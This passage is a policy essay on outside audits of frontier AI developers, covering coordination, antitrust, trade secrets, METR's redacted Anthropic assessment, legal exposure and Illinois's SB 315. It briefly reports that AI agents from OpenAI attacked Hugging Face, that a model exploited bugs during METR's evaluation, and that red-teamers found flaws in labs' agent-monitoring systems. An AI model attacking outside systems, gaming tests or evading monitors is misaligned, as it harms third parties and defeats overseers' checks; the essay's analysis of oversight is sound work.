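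Developers may not be in either game. Both games assume that companies earn more when everyone audits than when nobody does. If most of the harm from an accident fell on the public, each firm might earn 5 if both skipped the audit and only 4.5 if both audited. The firms would then have no shared problem to solve, even though everyone else would be worse off. They could still talk about competitive pressure, so a better test is how a company responds to a proposed rule with real penalties. A rule that also binds rivals benefits a company caught in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but not one that prefers a world without audits.

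*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord carries no penalties, and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) describes it as "morally binding". Such an accord could be enough in a Stag Hunt, because it gives each company a reason to expect that the others will audit, but it would change nothing in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The companies' patchy record on the 2023 White House commitments is not encouraging.

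In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a similar objection to Amodei's evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but Karpf replies that these supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

Trust also requires companies to know what their rivals have done. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits on new models, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare across companies, and *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) adds that developers could game it. An outside evaluator with good access could check whether each company kept to such a limit, which is why Amodei treats embedding evaluators as the key step in verifying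 any agreement to slow down.

Developers' willingness to be audited probably depends on how long the audit delays a release. A company gains little by skipping an audit that takes a few days or runs alongside development, so developers may need only some assurance that their competitors won't skip it either. Such assurances are unlikely to be enough if the audit holds up a release for months, because a company that waits could lose its whole lead to one that doesn't.

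### Antitrust limits on acting together

Two firms in a Prisoner's Dilemma could sign a contract requiring either one to pay the other a fine if it skips an audit. But US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Courts condemn some of these outright, such as price-fixing, and judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. Agreeing to use the same tests looks like ordinary standard-setting, but agreeing not to release a model until its audit is finished is riskier because it also controls how fast new products reach customers.

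On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the complaint alleges that the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of the plaintiffs' subscriptions. It relies heavily on events of 12 September, when Amodei published the essay calling for a coordinated slowdown and the leaders of the other companies publicly supported it. The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement, which public support for a slowdown does not by itself prove.

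The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. So even on their view of the law, a developer can commission its own audit and wait for the result, and can lobby for a law requiring its rivals to do the same.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered that companies could begin without waiting for an exemption. Earlier in 2026, some senators had tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for exemptions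 while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson was giving a personal opinion, but he might bring a case against the companies, so his view is hard for their lawyers to ignore.

Antitrust experts mostly oppose an exemption too, though many would like clearer guidance. Several experts on the panel surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought the rule of reason could already handle legitimate cooperation, and one suggested leaving safety to a standard-setting organisation. Another warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. The Chamber, a business group, published a selection of anonymous answers, so they are more useful for understanding the arguments than for measuring opinion in the field.

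One respondent doubted that agencies and courts are allowed to weigh safety against lost competition, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. In that case, an engineers' association had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was unreasonable. Courts could reject a similar argument from AI companies that agreed to delay their releases for safety.

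Developers have safer ways to cooperate. Evan Miller, writing from private practice, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Several of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described. Developers could request one before joining a shared testing scheme, but it wouldn't stop subscribers from suing. A law requiring every developer to wait for an audit would protect the companies better, because they wouldn't need to agree on anything among themselves.

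## Secrecy, security and legal exposure

Developers worry that an auditor will leak trade secrets, lose control of model weights, spread dangerous information or produce evidence for a lawsuit. How serious each worry is depends largely on how much access the auditor has. A law that made every developer wait for an audit would stop rivals from gaining on the company under audit, but it would not change what the auditor learns or writes down.

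### Trade secrets

An evaluator with black-box access to a released model learns little that a rival couldn't learn by becoming a customer. If the model is unreleased, the evaluator also learns how good it is, but not how the company made it. The risk becomes serious when evaluators see internal documents, training records or the model's inner workings, or interview staff. They may find out which experiments failed and which changes to the training method brought the largest gains. A rival could use that knowledge without copying any files, and an evaluator can't unlearn it. METR has worked with five competing developers, so one small organisation may hold secrets from all of them.

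The law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner can show it to an auditor under a non-disclosure agreement and keep that protection, but publishing it ends the protection permanently. A company can therefore reasonably allow close inspection but object to publishing what the inspectors saw.

Developers also have a safety argument for secrecy. A published audit could help slower companies catch up, and in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a leader takes more risks when its lead is smaller. This argument favors whichever company is ahead, but it could still be right.

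### METR's assessment of Anthropic

These concerns shaped METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which tried to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff to the work, which ran at the company from 12 August to 29 October and included about fifteen interviews.

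Anthropic showed METR measurements from its main stages of training, figures for computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models, its own estimates of how much AI was helping, and forecasts for a future model. METR called this access unprecedented, in a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could also decline individual requests. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

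Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on Anthropic's version had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

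Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It allowed METR to publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said these confidential details might help rival developers move faster. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement from better methods rather than more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted kept secret.

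Readers can examine the benchmark argument, which on its own is compatible with anything from a slight acceleration to a near tripling, but they cannot check the other evidence that led METR to settle on a figure of about two. They also cannot check why METR thought AI was responsible for most of the change. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for that belief. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. Mowshowitz adds that the analysis of bottlenecks is missing too, although bottlenecks could decide whether progress keeps accelerating. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

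Even so, the public learned more from the exercise than it would have from Anthropic alone. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private numbers that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low. But METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold by then.

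According to Sato, the cuts to METR's GPT-5 evaluation were minor. The Anthropic assessment went much deeper, and more of the important evidence had to stay secret. Deeper access lets an evaluator reach a better-informed verdict, but it can also make that verdict harder for others to check, because the best evidence about a company's research is often what its rivals most want to see.

The redactions have since led to a dispute with the British Parliament. On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic to ask for an unredacted version of the report. Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". In a reply with the same title,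 Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that a good reason not to publish something is not a reason to withhold it from a committee.

Byrne has a point, since Anthropic said it was concerned about other developers, and they would not see a confidential copy. Anthropic could answer that it has no contract with Parliament like the one it has with METR. In December 2018, another Commons committee published internal Facebook emails that a Californian court had sealed.

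### Stolen weights and dangerous information

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and the developer can never get the weights back. Auditors add to this risk mainly when they have white-box access, especially if a copy of the weights leaves the company's computers. An evaluator with black-box access never holds the weights, but a thief who stole its account credentials could use an unreleased model, or one without guardrails, until somebody noticed.

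Evaluators have lost credentials to attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March. The key worked only for public models, but the thieves used $600,000 worth of credits, and *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that nobody noticed for weeks. In May attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident, but it treated both as near-misses and spent more on security. *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an intruder used an idle account to obtain 29 keys at Comet, which makes software that companies use to test AI applications.

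None of these incidents involved model weights. They support refusing to send weights to an evaluator's servers, or insisting on short-lived keys and monitoring how evaluators use them, but they are a poor reason to refuse testing altogether.

Black-box testing can reveal dangerous information, particularly if the evaluator has a version of the model without guardrails. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may produce usable instructions, so evaluators have good reason to publish the conclusion and keep the transcripts secret. Few people would object to such redaction.

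Reports on a company's defences can also help attackers. In 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Later, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. The account of the OpenAI exercise described the monitoring system as it stood in July or earlier, and was published in October. By then, Bot Mutiny reports, OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected systems in use, though METR had not verified this. Security researchers commonly tell the owner about a flaw first and publish later. This answers the objection when the owner can fix the flaw, but waiting a few months doesn't make it safe to publish a flaw that has no known fix.

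### Audit findings in court

Written findings create legal risk at every access level. A black-box test can show that a model is faulty, and internal documents and interviews can also show that the company knew about the fault.

American courts often judge negligence by weighing the burden of a precaution against the expected harm it would prevent. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in 1947. A defendant is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of taking the precaution, *P* is the probability of an accident without it and *L* is the loss the accident would cause.

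Suppose a $2 million fix would prevent an accident that would cause $500 million of damage. If the company reasonably puts the chance of the accident at 0.1%, the expected loss is $0.5 million, and it can defend not paying for the fix. If an auditor then shows that the chance is 2%, the expected loss is $10 million, and the same decision looks negligent. The model is no more dangerous than before, but the company is in a much worse legal position if it does nothing.

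An audit report also records when a company was warned about a fault, so a company that leaves the fault unfixed can't later claim that nobody warned it. In California, a jury can award punitive damages, on top of compensation, against a defendant that consciously disregarded other people's safety. An ignored warning from the company's own auditor would be strong evidence of such disregard.

For now, a company that doesn't look for faults has fewer documents that could be used against it in court. This protection is only partial, because a court can also ask what a reasonable company would have found out. Refusing an audit looks more careless as audits become more common.

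Plaintiffs in a lawsuit can usually demand relevant documents, including audit reports. A company might try to prevent this by having its lawyers hire the auditor, so that the report counts as confidential legal work, but this doesn't always succeed. After a hacker stole the data of about 100 million Americans from the bank Capital One in 2019, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security firm's report on the breach, even though a law firm had arranged the work. The court concluded that the bank would have obtained a similar report even without the prospect of a lawsuit.

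Drafts also create legal risk. A plaintiff who obtained METR's first draft of its review of Anthropic's sabotage report could quote the eight criticisms that METR later dropped.

Audit evidence can also help a defendant. If the subscribers' lawsuit over an alleged slowdown agreement proceeds, an evaluator's notes on why a company delayed a model could help either side. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the old rate would probably help Anthropic.

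Investors can also sue, and companies that sell shares to the public must warn buyers about risks. On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that precedes a US share offering. It contains more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. One disclosure is that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

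A general warning like this is easy for a company to make and helps protect it if investors later complain. But a warning that something might happen can be misleading if the company knows it already has. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors pursue such a claim against Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet had left its general warnings about privacy unchanged after discovering a bug that exposed Google+ users' data. The investors cited an internal memo warning that the bug would draw regulators' attention if it became public. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

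An outside assessment can make a general warning out of date in the same way. Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates progress, and Cotra quotes the share filing as saying the company "may imminently meet" it. METR published its assessment on 5 November, and Cotra read it as evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. The timing doesn't prove that METR's work prompted the change. But once a credible evaluator has published such a finding, a company takes a legal risk by continuing to describe the event as a future possibility.

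Regulators can also use audit findings. California's SB 53 forbids large frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their safety frameworks, so a compliance audit that found a broken commitment could become evidence of a violation.

Much of this legal exposure is good for the public because it gives companies a reason to fix the faults they know about. Companies have a stronger objection when a finding is wrong or when nobody yet knows how to fix the problem. The exposure is also uneven, because a company that agrees to an audit takes on legal risk that a competitor with the same fault can avoid by refusing one.

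### Confidentiality terms and on-site review

Confidentiality terms can limit the damage from redactions, as in METR's agreement with Anthropic. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended significantly on it, so readers at least knew that most of the key evidence was missing. Similarly, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied its report both with and without redactions, so METR could see exactly what the public would not see.

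A company can get around such terms by leaving sensitive evidence out of its report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concerns an Anthropic report that had no specific redactions for METR to comment on but relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to exclude that evidence. A second evaluator, perhaps a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, could read the same evidence under the same terms and say publicly whether it agreed. The public would then have a second opinion, and the data would stay hidden from rivals.

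On-site review greatly reduces the risk of theft because weights and documents stay on the company's own systems, but the company may still decide what the reviewers see. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic had given METR employee-level access to its internal systems by October 2026.

Ottenheimer (2026), in *METR DFIR Role*, makes that criticism of METR's investigation of an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR worked on OpenAI's premises with data that OpenAI had assembled. For the first two visits it had only 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion, and it received the full set on the third. OpenAI's safeguards were outside the agreed scope. Ottenheimer is a hostile critic, but the limits he describes are specific and, by his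 account, come from METR's own report. The investigators also left knowing what they had learned, so on-site review protects ideas less well than files.

### Secure computing

Sometimes the evaluator has secrets too. If a developer sees the test questions in advance, it can train its model to pass. Secure computing offers a way to run a test without either side seeing the other's material:

1. The developer encrypts the model's weights, and the evaluator encrypts the test.
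2. Both send their files to a protected area of a processor, which the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read.
3. The processor issues a signed fingerprint of the program it is about to run. Both sides check that this is the program they agreed on, then release their decryption keys.
4. The program runs the test, outputs only the agreed result and deletes everything else.

Such a result can leak very little information. A score out of 1,000 has 1,001 possible values, or about 10 bits of information, while the weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, take up 8 trillion bits. So the method is well suited to protecting weights if the hardware is sound. Researchers have broken protections of this kind when they had physical access to the machine, so the evaluator's questions may not be safe on a computer in the developer's building.

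A bare score can also hide the most important finding. METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, depended heavily on how METR counted the runs in which the model exploited bugs. An evaluator who received only one number might never have known about those runs. The fingerprint shows which model the evaluator tested, but not whether the company gives its customers or staff the same one. Secure hardware is also no substitute for interviewing employees or judging whether a safety argument makes sense. The secrets that Anthropic redacted were mostly facts about its research, and a valuable fact like that can be stated in a single sentence.

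### Safe harbours for outside researchers

Some researchers test models without a contract with the developer. The developer then has no right to redact their findings, but it can close their accounts or sue them if they break its terms of service. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish researchers who follow certain rules, such as reporting a flaw privately before publishing it and not harming other users. A developer can make the promise itself, or lawmakers can write it into law.

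The US Justice Department has had a limited safe harbour since 2022, when it told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts. It also covers only security research, so someone who studies whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice may fall outside it. A safe harbour would reveal few of a developer's secrets because it protects people who have only ordinary access, but for the same reason it can't replace an audit of what happens inside the company.

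### California's SB 813

Some proposals would also protect the developer. One was the original version of California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in February 2025. According to BillTrack50's *CA SB813*, the state's Attorney General would have designated private organisations to set safety standards and certify AI models. A certified developer would have gained a defence against lawsuits over injuries or property damage caused by its AI.

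This would have addressed the uneven legal exposure that audits create. A company that agreed to an assessment would have been safer in court than one that refused, and would have known in advance what standard it had to meet. Supporters could also argue that certification would prevent some accidents, whereas lawsuits only compensate people afterwards.

Critics of this bargain objected that a private body could approve a model before anyone knew how it would fail, which would make it harder for people injured by that failure to win compensation. A certified developer would also have less reason to fix faults that emerged later. The certificate's value would depend on tests that are still immature and on certifiers whom the developers might be paying.

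The bill changed a great deal before it passed. By January 2026 it proposed a state commission on AI standards, according to Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), and the bill's listed sponsor was Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification. The final version has neither the commission nor the legal defence. The state Senate gave final approval by 37 votes to none on 30 August, and the governor signed the bill on 9 September. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the law as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January. A state agency then has until the start of 2028 to set the criteria for designating independent verification organisations.

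The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require any developer to hire one of these organisations. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can therefore cite its audit as a sign of care, but a jury can still find the developer careless. The law does not prevent the injured person from using the auditor's findings. It gives some help to a company that fears written findings, but probably not enough to persuade it to accept an audit.

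Lawmakers could instead keep audit reports out of lawsuits while leaving developers liable for the harm they cause. US law already treats the National Transportation Safety Board's air crash reports this way. Victims cannot use them in a suit for damages, but they can prove the same facts with other evidence. A similar rule for AI audits would reduce the legal risk of looking for faults, but it would also make it harder for victims to show that a company knew about a fault and did not fix it.

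## The objection that AI auditing is not ready

On 6 July 2026 Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the first American law to require frontier developers to undergo outside audits every year. California's law, by contrast, lets developers decide whether to hire an auditor. The trade associations that fought SB 315 argued mainly that nobody yet knows how to do the audits it requires.

### What Illinois requires

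The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its audit requirement applies only to developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. From 1 January 2028, these developers must hire an independent third party for the audit every year. A company that crosses the threshold after that date has 90 days to comply.

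The Act is about catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. It counts only three kinds of incident: a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a model carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; and a model escaping the control of its developer or user.

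The auditor checks whether the company has complied with Section 10 of the Act, which requires it to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model it releases. The auditor must report whether the company substantially complied, describe any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls and explain the audit method. The company then has 30 days to publish the report. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, both in the published version and in the copy it gives the Attorney General.

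Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act. A company that fails to commission an audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For any company above the revenue threshold, $3 million is less than 0.6% of the previous year's revenue.

The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0. OpenAI and Anthropic testified for it, according to Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. On the day of the House vote, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to fit the laws of California, New York and Illinois, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) lists the industry groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry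 Association and the Chamber of Progress among the opponents. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to the audits in committee.

### The case the opponents made

The Act tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), the association replied that no such standards exist for the safety of frontier models. Nobody certifies or licenses auditors for this work either, and the Act doesn't appoint anyone to start. NetChoice concluded that developers faced an "impossible choice" between finding auditors who don't exist and paying penalties of up to $3 million. (The limit for a first violation is $1 million.)

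CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) made much the same case to the governor. It added that evaluations would be inconsistent, so two companies with similar practices might get different verdicts from different auditors. TechNet's representative, Ninia Linero, told a Senate committee that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety without national standards or certification.

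Some of this criticism changed the bill. John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, had complained that nothing in an early version would stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor. Lawmakers then required auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. They also moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028. Linero made her objection after those amendments, so they had not satisfied TechNet.

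NetChoice also objected to two undefined terms, but neither appears in the operative sections of the version the Senate had passed five days before NetChoice testified. It said the bill never defined an "unreasonable catastrophic risk", and asked whether a 0.1% or 0.01% chance was reasonable. It also argued that a child's "severe emotional distress" was too subjective to audit. These would be good objections if the operative sections used those phrases. NetChoice may have been working from an earlier draft. A week later, NetChoice's *Veto Request Letter to Gov. Pritzker on Illinois SB 315* (2026) repeated the rest of the case but left out these objections.

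One of its examples, "meaningful human oversight", does appear in the Act, where it helps define which crimes and cyberattacks count as catastrophic risks. Lawyers could argue about borderline cases. But Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the California and New York laws define catastrophic risk consistently with Illinois's. Developers therefore have to interpret the phrase whether or not anyone audits them.

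The accusation that the audits would be "theater" is harder to dismiss. An auditor with no clear standard to apply can still write a report, collect a fee and leave the public thinking that someone has checked the model's safety. That would be worse than no audit if it made people less careful.

### The proposal to study auditing first

NetChoice and CCIA asked Illinois to find out whether auditing was feasible before requiring it. CCIA wanted the state to establish whether credible auditors exist, what standards they would apply, how to keep the auditors consistent and accountable, and whether they need a licence. It recommended the approach that Virginia and Connecticut had recently adopted. Virginia's law requires a state department to study the feasibility of independent verification organisations, including whether objective measures of AI risk exist and what it would cost to oversee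 the verifiers.

These are sensible questions, but a study would have trouble answering the one about the supply of auditors. Few firms will build a team to perform audits that nobody has to buy, so a survey taken before a mandate will probably find few qualified auditors. The state could then cite that result as a reason to wait longer. NetChoice wanted any audit duty to begin only after the study was complete and the "necessary foundational elements" were in place. Neither group proposed a deadline for putting those elements in place.

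Virginia is also studying a harder task than the one Illinois has set. Its study concerns verification against standards designed to prevent injury and property damage, which would require adequacy reviews. Illinois audits mainly check whether a company did what it had promised. Even if the Virginia study concluded that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, an Illinois audit might still be feasible.

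### Eighteen months to prepare

Supporters of SB 315 reply that developers and auditors have almost 18 months between the signing of the Act and the start of the audit duty. The NYU Stern Center thought this was enough time to develop the frameworks and the auditing methods. They will probably have longer in practice, because the Act requires a company to publish the report within 30 days of receiving it but sets no deadline for completing the audit. Some first reports may not appear until late 2028 or later. Auditors will also have records to examine, because California has required large developers to publish and follow frameworks since January 2026.

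NetChoice anticipated this reply and insisted that it was not just asking for more time. It objected that the Act doesn't give anyone the job of producing standards in the meantime, which is true. The state's emergency management agency must publish a yearly report from 2029, which may recommend changes to the Act, but the agency has no duty to write an auditing manual. The NYU Stern Center suggested that the agency issue non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate, which would cost little and answer much of the objection.

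Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one. Anthropic, which the law covers, has already promised in its policy to commission a yearly outside review of its main procedural commitments. That is close to what Illinois will require, so it is hard to call such an audit impossible. But a company and its chosen reviewer can agree on their own method, which won't necessarily let readers compare developers.

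### Compliance and adequacy

TechNet's worry that verdicts would be subjective would be decisive if auditors had to declare a model safe. The NYU Stern Center replies that they don't, because the Illinois audit is a compliance audit. This is mostly true, but some of the duties in Section 10 are much easier to check than others.

| Duty under Section 10 | Evidence an auditor could use | Where judgement comes in |
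|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and review it every year | Dated documents and approval records | Whether it properly covers the ten required topics |
| Publish and justify any material change within 30 days | Version history | Whether a change was material |
| Summarise risk assessments when releasing a model | Internal results, compared with the public summary | Whether the summary is fair |
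| Follow the framework | Test logs, decision records | How precisely the company worded its promises |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Internal estimates, compared with public claims | Whether the statement was reasonable and made in good faith |

An accountant could handle the first two rows with little knowledge of AI. The last row requires more, because an auditor would struggle to decide whether a company's account of its risks is misleading without forming some view of those risks. METR's objection to how Anthropic worded its research speed-up shows how subtle such judgements can be. TechNet's objection is therefore reasonable for this one part of the audit, though the Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

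The duty to follow the framework is the hardest to audit, because a company can word its commitments too vaguely to break. If a company promises that an outside team will test every new model for four weeks before release, and the team gets only three, any competent auditor can establish the breach from the dates. But if the company writes "we may also solicit external expert input", wording the NYU Stern Center quotes from an existing framework, it can comply without consulting anyone.

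An audit of this kind can therefore punish the more careful company. Every precise promise is one that an auditor might find broken, which could cost the company up to $3 million and bring bad headlines. Its lawyers may advise it to replace "will" with "may". The Act allows such changes if the company publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The Act limits how vague a framework can be by requiring it to describe the company's approach to ten topics, including setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, securing model weights and using third parties. But a company can describe its approach to each topic without committing itself to much, and the Act doesn't say how strict a threshold has to be.

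Professional accounting standards might help a little. American accountants who report on whether a company has met a set of criteria are supposed to make sure that the criteria are suitable, which includes being reasonably measurable. An accountant who applied this standard strictly would refuse to give an opinion on a promise that might mean nothing because it says "may". A less demanding one could leave the promise off the checklist. Readers could tell the difference only if the published report listed the promises the auditor couldn't test, and the Act doesn't clearly require such a list.

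Distinguishing compliance from adequacy answers the claim that the audits are impossible, but it makes it more plausible that they are theatre, because a clean audit is worth less when the framework is easier to satisfy. The NYU Stern Center accepts this and wants other states to set substantive standards for an adequate framework. Brundage and colleagues likewise argue that auditing needs meaningful standards and strong incentives to comply with them. Such standards would make the audits more useful, but would also bring back the difficult judgements that TechNet objected to.

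### Whether a mandate can create a profession

In Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, says that lawmakers looked into who could do the audits and were satisfied that small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could. Latham & Watkins, however, expects the requirements to shrink the pool of candidates considerably in the short term, because traditional auditors may not understand AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or sufficient independence.

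A small pool of auditors may be enough at first. Each covered company must be audited once a year, and GovAI counted only twelve companies with safety frameworks, some of which may fall outside the Act. Even if all twelve needed an audit in 2028, three or four capable firms could probably do the work. Demand could grow quickly after that. Crowell & Moring cites projections of about 30 models above the computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, although several of these will belong to the same developer.

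Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, agree with opponents of the Illinois law that the AI auditing profession does not exist, but they support the law. They argue that this is how professions usually begin. Underwriters Laboratories started testing electrical products in Chicago in 1894, when electricity was causing fires and manufacturers insisted that their goods were safe. After the crash of 1929, Congress made rules about who was qualified to examine companies, rather than judging for itself which ones were sound.

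Both authors help run a company that sells AI assurance, so they stand to gain from the profession they describe. The history they give also supports Illinois less than they suggest. In their account, a profession forms after someone finds a way to measure the new technology. Accountants already had established methods and state licences when Congress passed the securities laws of 1933 and 1934, which greatly enlarged their profession. Illinois is asking for auditors while people still disagree about what to measure, at least beyond compliance with a company's own promises.

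They also claim that the Act forbids the research relationships that many specialist evaluators have with developers. The Act actually forbids a "financial interest" in the other party, but doesn't define the phrase. It is therefore unclear whether a non-profit such as METR, which takes no money from developers but uses their models for free, could be an auditor. The Attorney General could settle this with a page of guidance. Early guidance would help, because METR is one of the few organisations that have done similar work.

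NetChoice's response to a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, suggests that readiness is not its only objection to AI auditing. The bill would provide what NetChoice said was missing in Illinois, because the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* explains that these independent verification organisations would audit developers twice a year and whenever the centre's director asked. NetChoice's policy director, Patrick Hedger, still called the auditing regime "aggressive" and warned that it could put trade secrets at risk.

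NetChoice is entitled to more than one objection, and trade secrets are a legitimate concern. But its response suggests that a licensing system would not have won its support in Illinois. The federal plan is still under consideration. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, have introduced a bill that would require independent audits of large frontier developers.

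### What tests of a model can establish

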